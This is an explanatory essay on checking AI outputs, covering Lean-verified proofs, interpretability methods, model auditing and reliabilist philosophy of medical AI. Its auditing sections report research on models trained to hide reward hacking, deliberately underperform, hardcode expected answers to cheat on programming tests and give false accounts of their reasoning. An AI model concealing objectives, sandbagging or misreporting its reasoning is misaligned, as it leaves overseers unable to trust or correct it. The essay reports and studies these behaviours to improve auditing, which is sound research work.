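Twenty independent rounds miss a wrong answer less than one time in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each round takes about three million multiplications, so twenty take 60 million instead of a billion. The guarantee holds for every question, including kinds that are new to the box, and even if the box's answers are chosen to deceive us. But the box must not be able to predict the coin tosses. If it could predict that we would use $(1, 0)$, it could put any error in the second column without being caught.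 We also have to do our own arithmetic correctly. Passing doesn't make an answer 99.9999% likely to be right, because if a box is always wrong, every answer that passes is wrong too.

Other tasks become checkable if the box supplies evidence with its answer. Suppose we ask whether some guests can sit at two tables with no enemies at the same table. If the answer is yes, the box can give a seating plan. If it is no, the box can give a ring of an odd number of guests, such as five, in which each guest is an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the two tables, which is impossible with an odd number. Such a ring exists whenever no seating plan works. We can check either kind of evidence without knowing how the box found it.

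### Proofs that a computer has checked

A mathematical proof is evidence of this kind, but a long one can be too hard for people to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees could not fully certify Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, even after years of review. A computer can check a proof written in the programming language Lean. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic.

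On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. They form 372 families of related results and came from roughly 4,000 problems posed to the model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, found that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

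Readers of the other papers have to find the mistakes themselves. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised fourteen more. Hardly anyone had had time to read the papers, so three withdrawals in 722 do not imply an error rate of 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

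The papers with Lean code are in a much better position, provided someone has run the code and confirmed that it has no gaps. Lean's keyword "sorry" makes it accept a missing step, and an author can add an axiom that assumes the result. Running the code can be hard. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena post's author ran out of memory trying to check its 13 million lines, and succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes.

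Even then, the kernel checks only that the code proves the theorem stated in the code. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The Xena post gives a natural-looking Lean version that is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone typed the condition on $n$ as "at least 3 and at most 2", no number would meet it, and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

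The code may also prove a true and interesting theorem that isn't the one in the paper. Around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more. The post's author has no reason to think that the remaining checks will fail, but as of mid-November nobody had done them systematically.

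Comparing the two statements is easy when they are short and use definitions that experts have already checked, but harder when the definitions are new. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in the statement, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, because leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and so unprovable, but a proof would not expose a mistake that made the theorem easier.

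A Lean proof can also be sound when the written proof published with it is not. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing liquids can break down, and released both a paper and Lean code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the paper and the code do not correspond. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the code, but a student reading the paper to learn why can't assume that Lean has checked its argument.

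Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but a mathematician can still read a particular ten-line statement and see that it is right.

The kernel could also be wrong, and Lean has had a bug that could have let it accept a false proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in several languages, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the others. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that the kernels' errors are fully independent, but a kernel is small enough for people to study closely.

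The same article reports the most extreme case so far. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the non-profit organisation that develops Lean said it had run the code through its checker and had "full confidence" in the proof. No person could read all of the code, but Lean's standard library already stated the hypothesis in a few lines. If the code proves that statement, a mathematician can check in minutes what Alpöge and Claude have proved, but not how they proved it.

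## What looking inside adds

A mathematician can check a proof in Lean without knowing anything about the AI model that wrote it. Few other kinds of behaviour come with a proof, so we may want to look inside the system that produced them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much looking inside helps, using a microprocessor that engineers already understand completely.

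Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. The resulting simulation can run old video games and show the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as a brain with three behaviours (starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and studied it with standard methods from neuroscience.

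One method imitated studies of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Removing some transistors stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none of them is specific to a game, though a neuroscientist might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The experiment supports the causal claim that a particular game won't start without a particular transistor, but it gives little idea of which other programs would fail without it.

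The other methods did not do much better. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections and missed others. Another method picked out the chip's clock signal, which is real but reveals little about how the chip processes information.

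None of this produced the account that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who knows this can infer that a broken adder will spoil any program that adds, including programs nobody has tried.

The wiring diagram was still useful because it made the simulation possible. Anyone who has the diagram can find out how the chip responds to a program by running the program in simulation. But this is a black-box experiment on a copy of the chip, so the problem of untested inputs remains.

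Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from chips in many ways. They also think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single sum, because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers who have a language model's files have much the same access to it that Jonas and Kording had to the chip. The model converts its input into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer into probabilities for the next word. Researchers can record and change these activations.

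The simplest tool is a *probe*. Suppose we want to know whether a model registers that a user is conservative or liberal. We collect conversations in which we know the answer, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. We use half of the conversations to find a weighted sum of the activations that tends to be positive for conservatives and negative for liberals, then test it on the other half. If the sign is right 95% of the time, the activations carry the information. But this is only a correlation, and the model may not use the information, just as the transistors that varied with brightness did not control the brightness.

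Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a negative result could be more valuable. If no classifier could use the activations to tell the two kinds of user apart, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to their politics than any number of harmless answers. The reasoning is sound, but a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations can find information only if the model stores it in a simple form. A model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, so auditors will probably not get this result often.

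Single activations are hard to interpret because one of them may respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate these. It is a second network that converts a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list of *features* $f$, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the features as $\hat{x}$. A common version learns to make this quantity small:

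$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A person or, more usually, another language model then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example as "criticism of governments". This label, too, summarises a correlation, in this case between the feature's activity and the content of the passages.

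Researchers have to change an activation or a feature to find out whether it affects the output. They can set it to zero, or raise it and see how the answers change, which they call *steering*. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two inputs, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copy an activation from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris" to the second input, that activation influences which country's capital it names. This is evidence of causation, because the researchers set the value themselves.

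An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret than one that does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two parts, A and B, both copy the same input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Disabling either part alone changes nothing, even though the output depends only on these two parts. Researchers have also found backup parts in real language models that take over when the main ones are disabled.

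### Several explanations of one network

Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that still produces the behaviour when everything else is switched off. In the example above, A and B both pass this test, so there are two explanations.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many possible explanations of how one small network works. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute *exclusive or*, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The function can be computed as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among other ways. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, and they found 85 that computed the function perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 ways on average, which makes about 45,500 explanations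 in all.

The researchers also worked in the other direction. They started with two formulas and looked for places in the network that matched the steps of each, even when they changed the values. Both formulas fitted, in a total of 159 ways. Increasing the hidden layers from two units each to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

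Méloux and colleagues knew every number in the network, but not which simplified account of it to believe. This is not a case of observational equivalence, in which no permitted test can distinguish two systems.

Part of the problem is that the test for a circuit is too easy. *Dead Salmons* shows that further interventions can rule out all but one explanation in its small example. Suppose the input is 1 and we set A to 0. The real output stays at 1 because B is still 1, but the explanation that mentions only A predicts 0. Setting B to 0 refutes the explanation that mentions only B, so only the explanation that includes both survives. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring researchers to justify what an explanation leaves out. This should reduce the number of explanations, but nobody can try every intervention on a large model.

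Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model, even if other explanations do too. This seems right for stopping a model from making a particular mistake, but less satisfactory for predicting what it will do in untested conditions, where two explanations whose predictions have matched so far may give different ones.

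*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found the same problem of non-unique circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), even though language models are much larger and do many things at once. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), evidence about circuits also depends on analysis choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way.

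### Which input mattered

A more modest kind of explanation gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants, and one applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise their score. Two popular methods of *feature attribution*, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the applicant with a baseline, such as the average applicant. Both are *complete*, meaning the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's. Both are *linear*, meaning if the inputs don't interact, each one gets the share it would get on its own.

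Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such methods can be no better than guessing for questions like the applicant's. A model whose only input is income shows why. Suppose the baseline, an income of zero, scores 0 and an applicant who earns $50,000 scores 0.5. Income must then get a share of 0.5, because nothing else can account for the difference. But the score might rise steadily with income, or it might peak at $40,000 and then fall. The share is the same in both cases, although earning more would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

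A share of zero doesn't show that an input is irrelevant either. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from shares close to zero that certain entry requirements for clinical trials had no effect on survival results.

The theorem covers neural networks of reasonable complexity, because they can represent scores that bend in this way. The theorem is about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average in tests with eight standard datasets. Their remedy is to query the model many times. The applicant can enter a higher income and look at the new score without access to the model's inner workings. For a very small raise, the slope of the score at $50,000, called the *gradient*, is enough.

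### What auditors can ask for

Casper and colleagues argue that people who audit AI systems nevertheless need more than queries. They distinguish four main kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The outputs for any inputs the auditor chooses |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words |
| White-box | Everything in the model, including the ability to train it further |
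| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as training data, code and internal test results |

An auditor can find failures by querying a system but cannot rule them out this way, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. The auditor's choice of queries also affects the result. A developer who knows the queries in advance can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

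With white-box access, an auditor can search more efficiently. Instead of guessing, the auditor can use the gradient to find small changes to an input that would make a harmful output more likely. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability the developer suppressed comes back. Outside-the-box access, such as information about who supplied the training data, can suggest where to look. If those people were an unrepresentative group, the auditor can test for the biases they probably had.

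These seem to be the best arguments for wider access, and none of them requires understanding how the model works. The auditor uses the extra access to produce new behaviour, then observes it. Casper and colleagues also hope that a thorough understanding of a model's computations could provide evidence that certain failures do not exist. That would go beyond what finite testing can establish without further assumptions, but they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do it for large models.

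Developers worry that auditors might leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work through a restricted connection or at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers can test whether internal access helps by planting something in a model and seeing who finds it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another exercise in 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

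Four teams and one model are too few to show which tools made the difference, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator, because it could start afresh each time. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a bias towards Russia's interests, and trained the models not to reveal them. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour.

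The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The three most helpful tools were all black-box. In the best one, another model wrote varied opening passages and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against revealing it. On models with the stronger kind of training, the tools lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

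Sparse autoencoders helped little on average but made a large difference in one case. A model had a bias against regulating AI, which the agent found in only 1 of 16 attempts by chat. With the autoencoder, the agent saw active features about AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 attempts. Two black-box tools did better, each finding it in 15 attempts.

The agent may also partly explain these results. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, but the agent failed to work out that the model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might infer more from the same evidence.

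An auditor's success also depends on how much the model's answers reveal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often models stated a planted bias and how often black-box audits discovered it. This correlation makes internal tools hard to judge, because a tool may seem to help when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated the two by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car, that depended on up to four of ten facts. Some of the models learned to give the true rule as their reason, some learned to give a false one, and some learned to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's answers, and usually one other kind of evidence, and had to predict the other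 90. The table shows the percentage it got right, with a margin of error of about two points:

| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best method using gradients | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

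When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradients improved predictions by about four or five points, and the other internal tools didn't reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think gradients helped because they measure how much the decision depends on each fact, while the other tools mostly reflected which facts the model was reading.

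A correct assumption about the rule was almost as useful as looking inside. One program that couldn't look inside assumed that the rule was a *decision tree*, a short series of questions about the facts, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten answers. It scored between 76.3% and 78.5%.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted behaviour may be unusually easy for internal tools to detect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied odd behaviour that arose by itself. For example, when they showed Google's Gemma 3 code that picks a whole number from 2 to 11, the model described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two quantities "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

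This controlled experiment on inputs found a cause without any internal access. An automated version of the investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on thousands of behaviours, then asked AI agents to predict whether a particular edit to the input would change what the model did. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in words. None of the three tools improved the predictions, even with agents much stronger than Haiku 4.5.

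The tools' reports usually mentioned the relevant part of the input and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's reports described that part of the input as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, so an agent can spot it without knowing what causes what. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the conversation itself, where nothing looks out of place.

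The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The finding is therefore evidence against three ways of reading activations, but it provides little evidence about interventions.

Some defenders of these tools say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which one of the tools had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. They found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the defence, but there were only four cases, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

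Tools that examine a model's internals would be most valuable for questions that changing the input can't settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test but didn't mention it. Nobody can independently check a tool's answer to such a question, so the main evidence of how far to trust it is its results on questions with known answers. So far, those results give reason for caution.

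### What a model writes about itself

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is an output, but it also becomes input for the rest of the response, so the reasoning can be one of the causes of the answer. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model's answer changes to B, the hint made the difference, and a faithful account of the reasoning should include it. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models' written reasoning can leave out such influences. Later work, including that of Karvonen and colleagues, has also found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use, without planted hints.

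Reasoning that is sometimes unfaithful can still be informative. Harry Mayne and colleagues argued in 2026 that models' explanations of themselves help people predict the models' behavior. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, true explanations raised accuracy by 8.8 points and false ones lowered it by 1.9. At those rates, using the explanations would improve accuracy on average if more than about 18% of the models explained themselves truthfully. But the average is a poor guide for an auditor who suspects concealment, because a model that hides its objective is also likely to give a false explanation.

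Training can make models report the influence of hints more faithfully, but the improvement may not carry over to other influences. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that gained 35 points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

A model's account of itself would be especially valuable if the model had information about its own workings that outsiders lack. Earlier studies with hints disagreed about whether models have this advantage. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to an input would change a model's behaviour. Each learned to predict itself and, in a separate version, to predict the other from the same data. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but the two did equally well.

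## Whether a good record is enough to justify belief

Neither tools for inspecting a large AI model's inner workings nor the model's own account of itself can yet explain most of what it does. Users often have little more to go on than its track record, as doctors did with aspirin in 1960. Suppose a program has correctly classified 95% of the moles it has examined in photographs, and it now classifies a patient's mole as harmless. Is her doctor justified in believing that it is?

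The philosopher Paul Humphreys described the doctor's difficulty in 2009. He called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its elements that are relevant to knowledge, and *essentially* opaque if human limits mean the person could never know them all. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that opacity is therefore relative to a person, and that different people need to know different elements. A developer could print out every number in the mole program and still not know which features of a mole it responds to.

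Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. On this theory, called *reliabilism*, the believer doesn't have to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. For example, people were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone knew how an eye forms an image.

### Computational reliabilism

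Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, and Durán extended it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). Their theory, *computational reliabilism*, holds that a person is justified in believing a program's output if the program is reliable.

Reliability here is a tendency, so a good record is only evidence of it. Suppose 1,024 programs guess at random whether each of ten moles is harmless. On average one of them will get all ten right, but it will do no better than a coin on the eleventh. The doctor therefore needs reasons to think that the record reflects a real tendency. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons, which Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply to medicine. For the mole program they might work as follows:

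1. *Verification and validation.* Engineers verify the program by comparing its answers with known solutions, for example by checking that the clinic's copy gives the same answers as the original on a standard set of files. They validate it by comparing its reports with what pathologists found when they examined the moles under a microscope.
2. *Robustness analysis.* Engineers rotate the photographs or change the lighting, to check that the answer depends on the mole.
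3. *A history of successes and failures.* They look at how well similar methods worked in earlier programs. Durán's example of a failure is Therac-25, a machine for radiation treatment that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to stop a software fault from causing harm.
4. *Expert knowledge.* Dermatologists judge whether a photograph contains enough information for a diagnosis, and whether the examples used in training had the right labels.

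If all four turn out well, the doctor has good reasons to believe the report, even though none of them explains how the program produced it.

Durán now groups reasons for believing a system's output into three types: technical performance, connections with established science, and the judgement of the wider scientific community. He argues that technical performance is not enough by itself. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Its AUC was 0.954, which means it had about a 95% chance of giving a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal. Durán mistakenly takes this figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on labels assigned at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the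 original score did not come from memorising the photographs.

Durán thinks nobody should believe this network's verdicts, because it uses nothing researchers know about crime. Doctors were right to trust aspirin without a theory of how it worked, so this may seem too strict, but Wu and Zhang's tests do not show that the network responded to faces. It may have been responding to some other difference between the two sets of photographs, although Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting and clothing. Established science gives little reason to expect a face to reveal a criminal record. A flaw in the photographs is therefore the more likely explanation, just as chance was the more likely explanation for the apparent effects of retroactive prayer.

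The third type of reason is scientific debate about a program's results, which Durán counts as evidence about the program's reliability. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a team using a program from the company BenevolentAI proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment. Other doctors warned that it might weaken patients' defences against viruses, and researchers went on to test it. But once researchers have tested the drug, their belief in it rests mainly on those tests, and would be just as justified if someone had chosen the drug at random.

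### Reliable for which cases?

The mole program's record might look like this, with invented numbers. A dermatoscope is a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

| Photographs | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Light skin | 900 | 880 | 97.8% |
| Dark skin | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Dark skin, taken through a dermatoscope | 20 | 19 | 95% |

Suppose the patient has dark skin and the doctor used a dermatoscope. Her photograph belongs to the first, third and fourth rows, so the program's reliability for her could be 95% (first and fourth rows) or 70% (third row). If we narrow the class to her photograph alone, the program is either 100% or 0% reliable, and every true belief becomes justified. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right class the *generality problem*, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used it to argue against reliabilism in 1998.

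A reliabilist can reply that the doctor should use the narrowest class for which she has enough evidence. This rules out the figure for all patients, because she knows that the program does much worse on dark skin. But 20 photographs are too few to settle whether the dermatoscope solves the problem, since 19 right out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 75%. So the reply works best when someone knows a little about the mechanism behind the program's failures. If dark skin gives too little contrast in ordinary photographs, the dermatoscope may well help, but if the training data included too few patients with dark skin, it may not.

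The doctor also needs to know how often the program's "harmless" reports are right and how many melanomas it misses. If 50 of the 1,000 moles were melanomas, a program that always reported "harmless" would be right 95% of the time too. Its reports would come from a process that usually gives true answers, but she would learn nothing from them.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that test results alone can never justify belief in the reliability of a deep-learning model. One reason is that models with equal scores can behave differently in use, as the copies trained from different random seeds did. Another is that real data often contain so many kinds of unusual cases that even a large test misses some. Since the model is opaque, scientists can't work out in advance where it will fail.

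The first reason is good whenever conditions change. The second is weaker if the test cases are a random sample of real use. Each answer is either right or wrong, so a large sample gives a good estimate of the error rate however varied the cases are. Unusual cases are a bigger problem when errors in them do far more harm than ordinary errors. Duede thinks scientists' justification for relying on these models differs from the familiar justifications for trusting instruments and experts, and that philosophers still have to work out what it is. He doesn't conclude that scientists are wrong to rely on the models.

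### The person who reads the answer

Two doctors might hear the same sales talk and buy different programs for assessing moles. If only one program is reliable and neither doctor has seen any test results, then on Goldman's theory the doctor with the reliable program has justified beliefs and the other doesn't, even though both have the same reasons. This may be a good account of which doctor has knowledge, but it doesn't help either of them decide whether to trust their program.

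Durán and Formanek avoid this problem by requiring reasons to think the program is reliable. But most doctors could not collect or assess those reasons themselves. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, propose that independent certifiers do this for them. Developers would give the certifiers a list of the program's main parts, the important design choices and the problems they foresee. The doctor would then rely on a certificate, much as she relies on a regulator's approval of a drug. She still has to trust the certifier, but that is reasonable if other experts and the press are free to expose its mistakes.

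Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to the program and its user together, because a belief forms only when someone interprets the output. They work with a project developing a robot to explore places that may contain a radioactive bomb. If the robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may feel certain there is a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot's radiation map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe.

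A doctor who believes every report from the mole program will be right 95% of the time. Another doctor, who uses the program only for patients with light skin and sends the others to a specialist, will be right in 97.8% of the cases where she relies on it. The second doctor's way of forming beliefs is more reliable, even though both use the same program.

Finally, Schmidt and Blatt propose that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. Being right 98% of the time would be plenty for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but it can be too low for one that checks moles for melanoma. Suppose a report of "harmless" leaves a 2% chance of melanoma, and missing a melanoma is 200 times as bad as removing a mole unnecessarily. Leaving the mole alone then has an expected harm of $0.02 \times 200 = 4$, compared with 1 for removing it, so the doctor should remove it unless the chance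 of melanoma is below 1 in 200.

Some philosophers object that stakes affect only what people should do, not what they are justified in believing. On their view, the doctor may justifiably believe the mole is harmless and still remove it. The disagreement makes little practical difference if the program reports a probability, because the doctor can then choose the threshold herself.

### From belief to action

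Durán and Jongsma agree that being justified in believing a prediction is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups accept the prediction but weigh the risks differently. Similarly, a program that ranks treatments by how long patients survive may give the wrong advice to someone who cares more about avoiding pain.

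A hospital also has to consider who bears the errors. Even if it knows exactly how reliable the mole program is for each group, using it on everyone could be unfair, because patients with dark skin would get far worse diagnoses. More evidence about the program's reliability would not make this fair, though a better program or a different way of using it might.

Scientists constantly depend on work that they can't check, and many philosophers think this is acceptable only if they can trust someone who is answerable for it. A biologist who doesn't understand her microscope can trust the people who designed it. But Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that no one can take full responsibility for a deep-learning model's results, because nobody fully understands how the model reaches them. Koskinen's example of what can go wrong is a small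 printed patch that makes image-recognition programs report a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in the picture. Its designers were not entirely sure why it worked.

Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners that they don't fully understand. This doesn't answer Koskinen, because the scanner's engineers do understand it. A police dog that finds explosives is a better comparison. Nobody can trace how its brain recognises the smell, but its handler can answer for how it was trained, how often it was wrong in tests and when it is too tired to work. Similarly, a developer can answer for a program's tests and for the decision to release it. But nobody can explain why the program gave a particular answer, which matters most when someone challenges that answer. Koskinen seems right that this is a real loss, but it is less clear that science needs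 such explanations.

### The dispute in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether an AI system is accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Doctors have long used treatments such as aspirin without knowing how they work, and plausible explanations have often turned out to be wrong, as with the heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths.

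In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and instead use models they can read, such as a short list of rules. She thought readable models are often just as accurate. She also rejected using a second program to explain the black box afterwards, because if the explanation matched the original model completely, nobody would need the original. She complained that *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer, do not "explain anything except where the network is looking".

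*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) replies that an explanation can be useful without being completely accurate. It cites a study of radiologists who used an AI system to look for lung lesions. Adding saliency maps raised their accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, because the radiologists became better at telling when to follow or overrule the system. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement either, but people still find them useful.

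The evidence on whether explanations help doctors is mixed, as Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge. Some methods produce reassuring explanations even for untrained models. In other studies, explanations made people more likely to accept the computer's answer uncritically, or made them perform worse than they did without one. Rudin's argument shows that a simpler explanation must leave something out, but the doctor may not need what is left out. A trial can determine whether a particular kind of explanation helps doctors, even if it doesn't settle how faithful the explanation is.

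Both sides can learn from a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they died less often than other patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because they worried that it had learned the same pattern.

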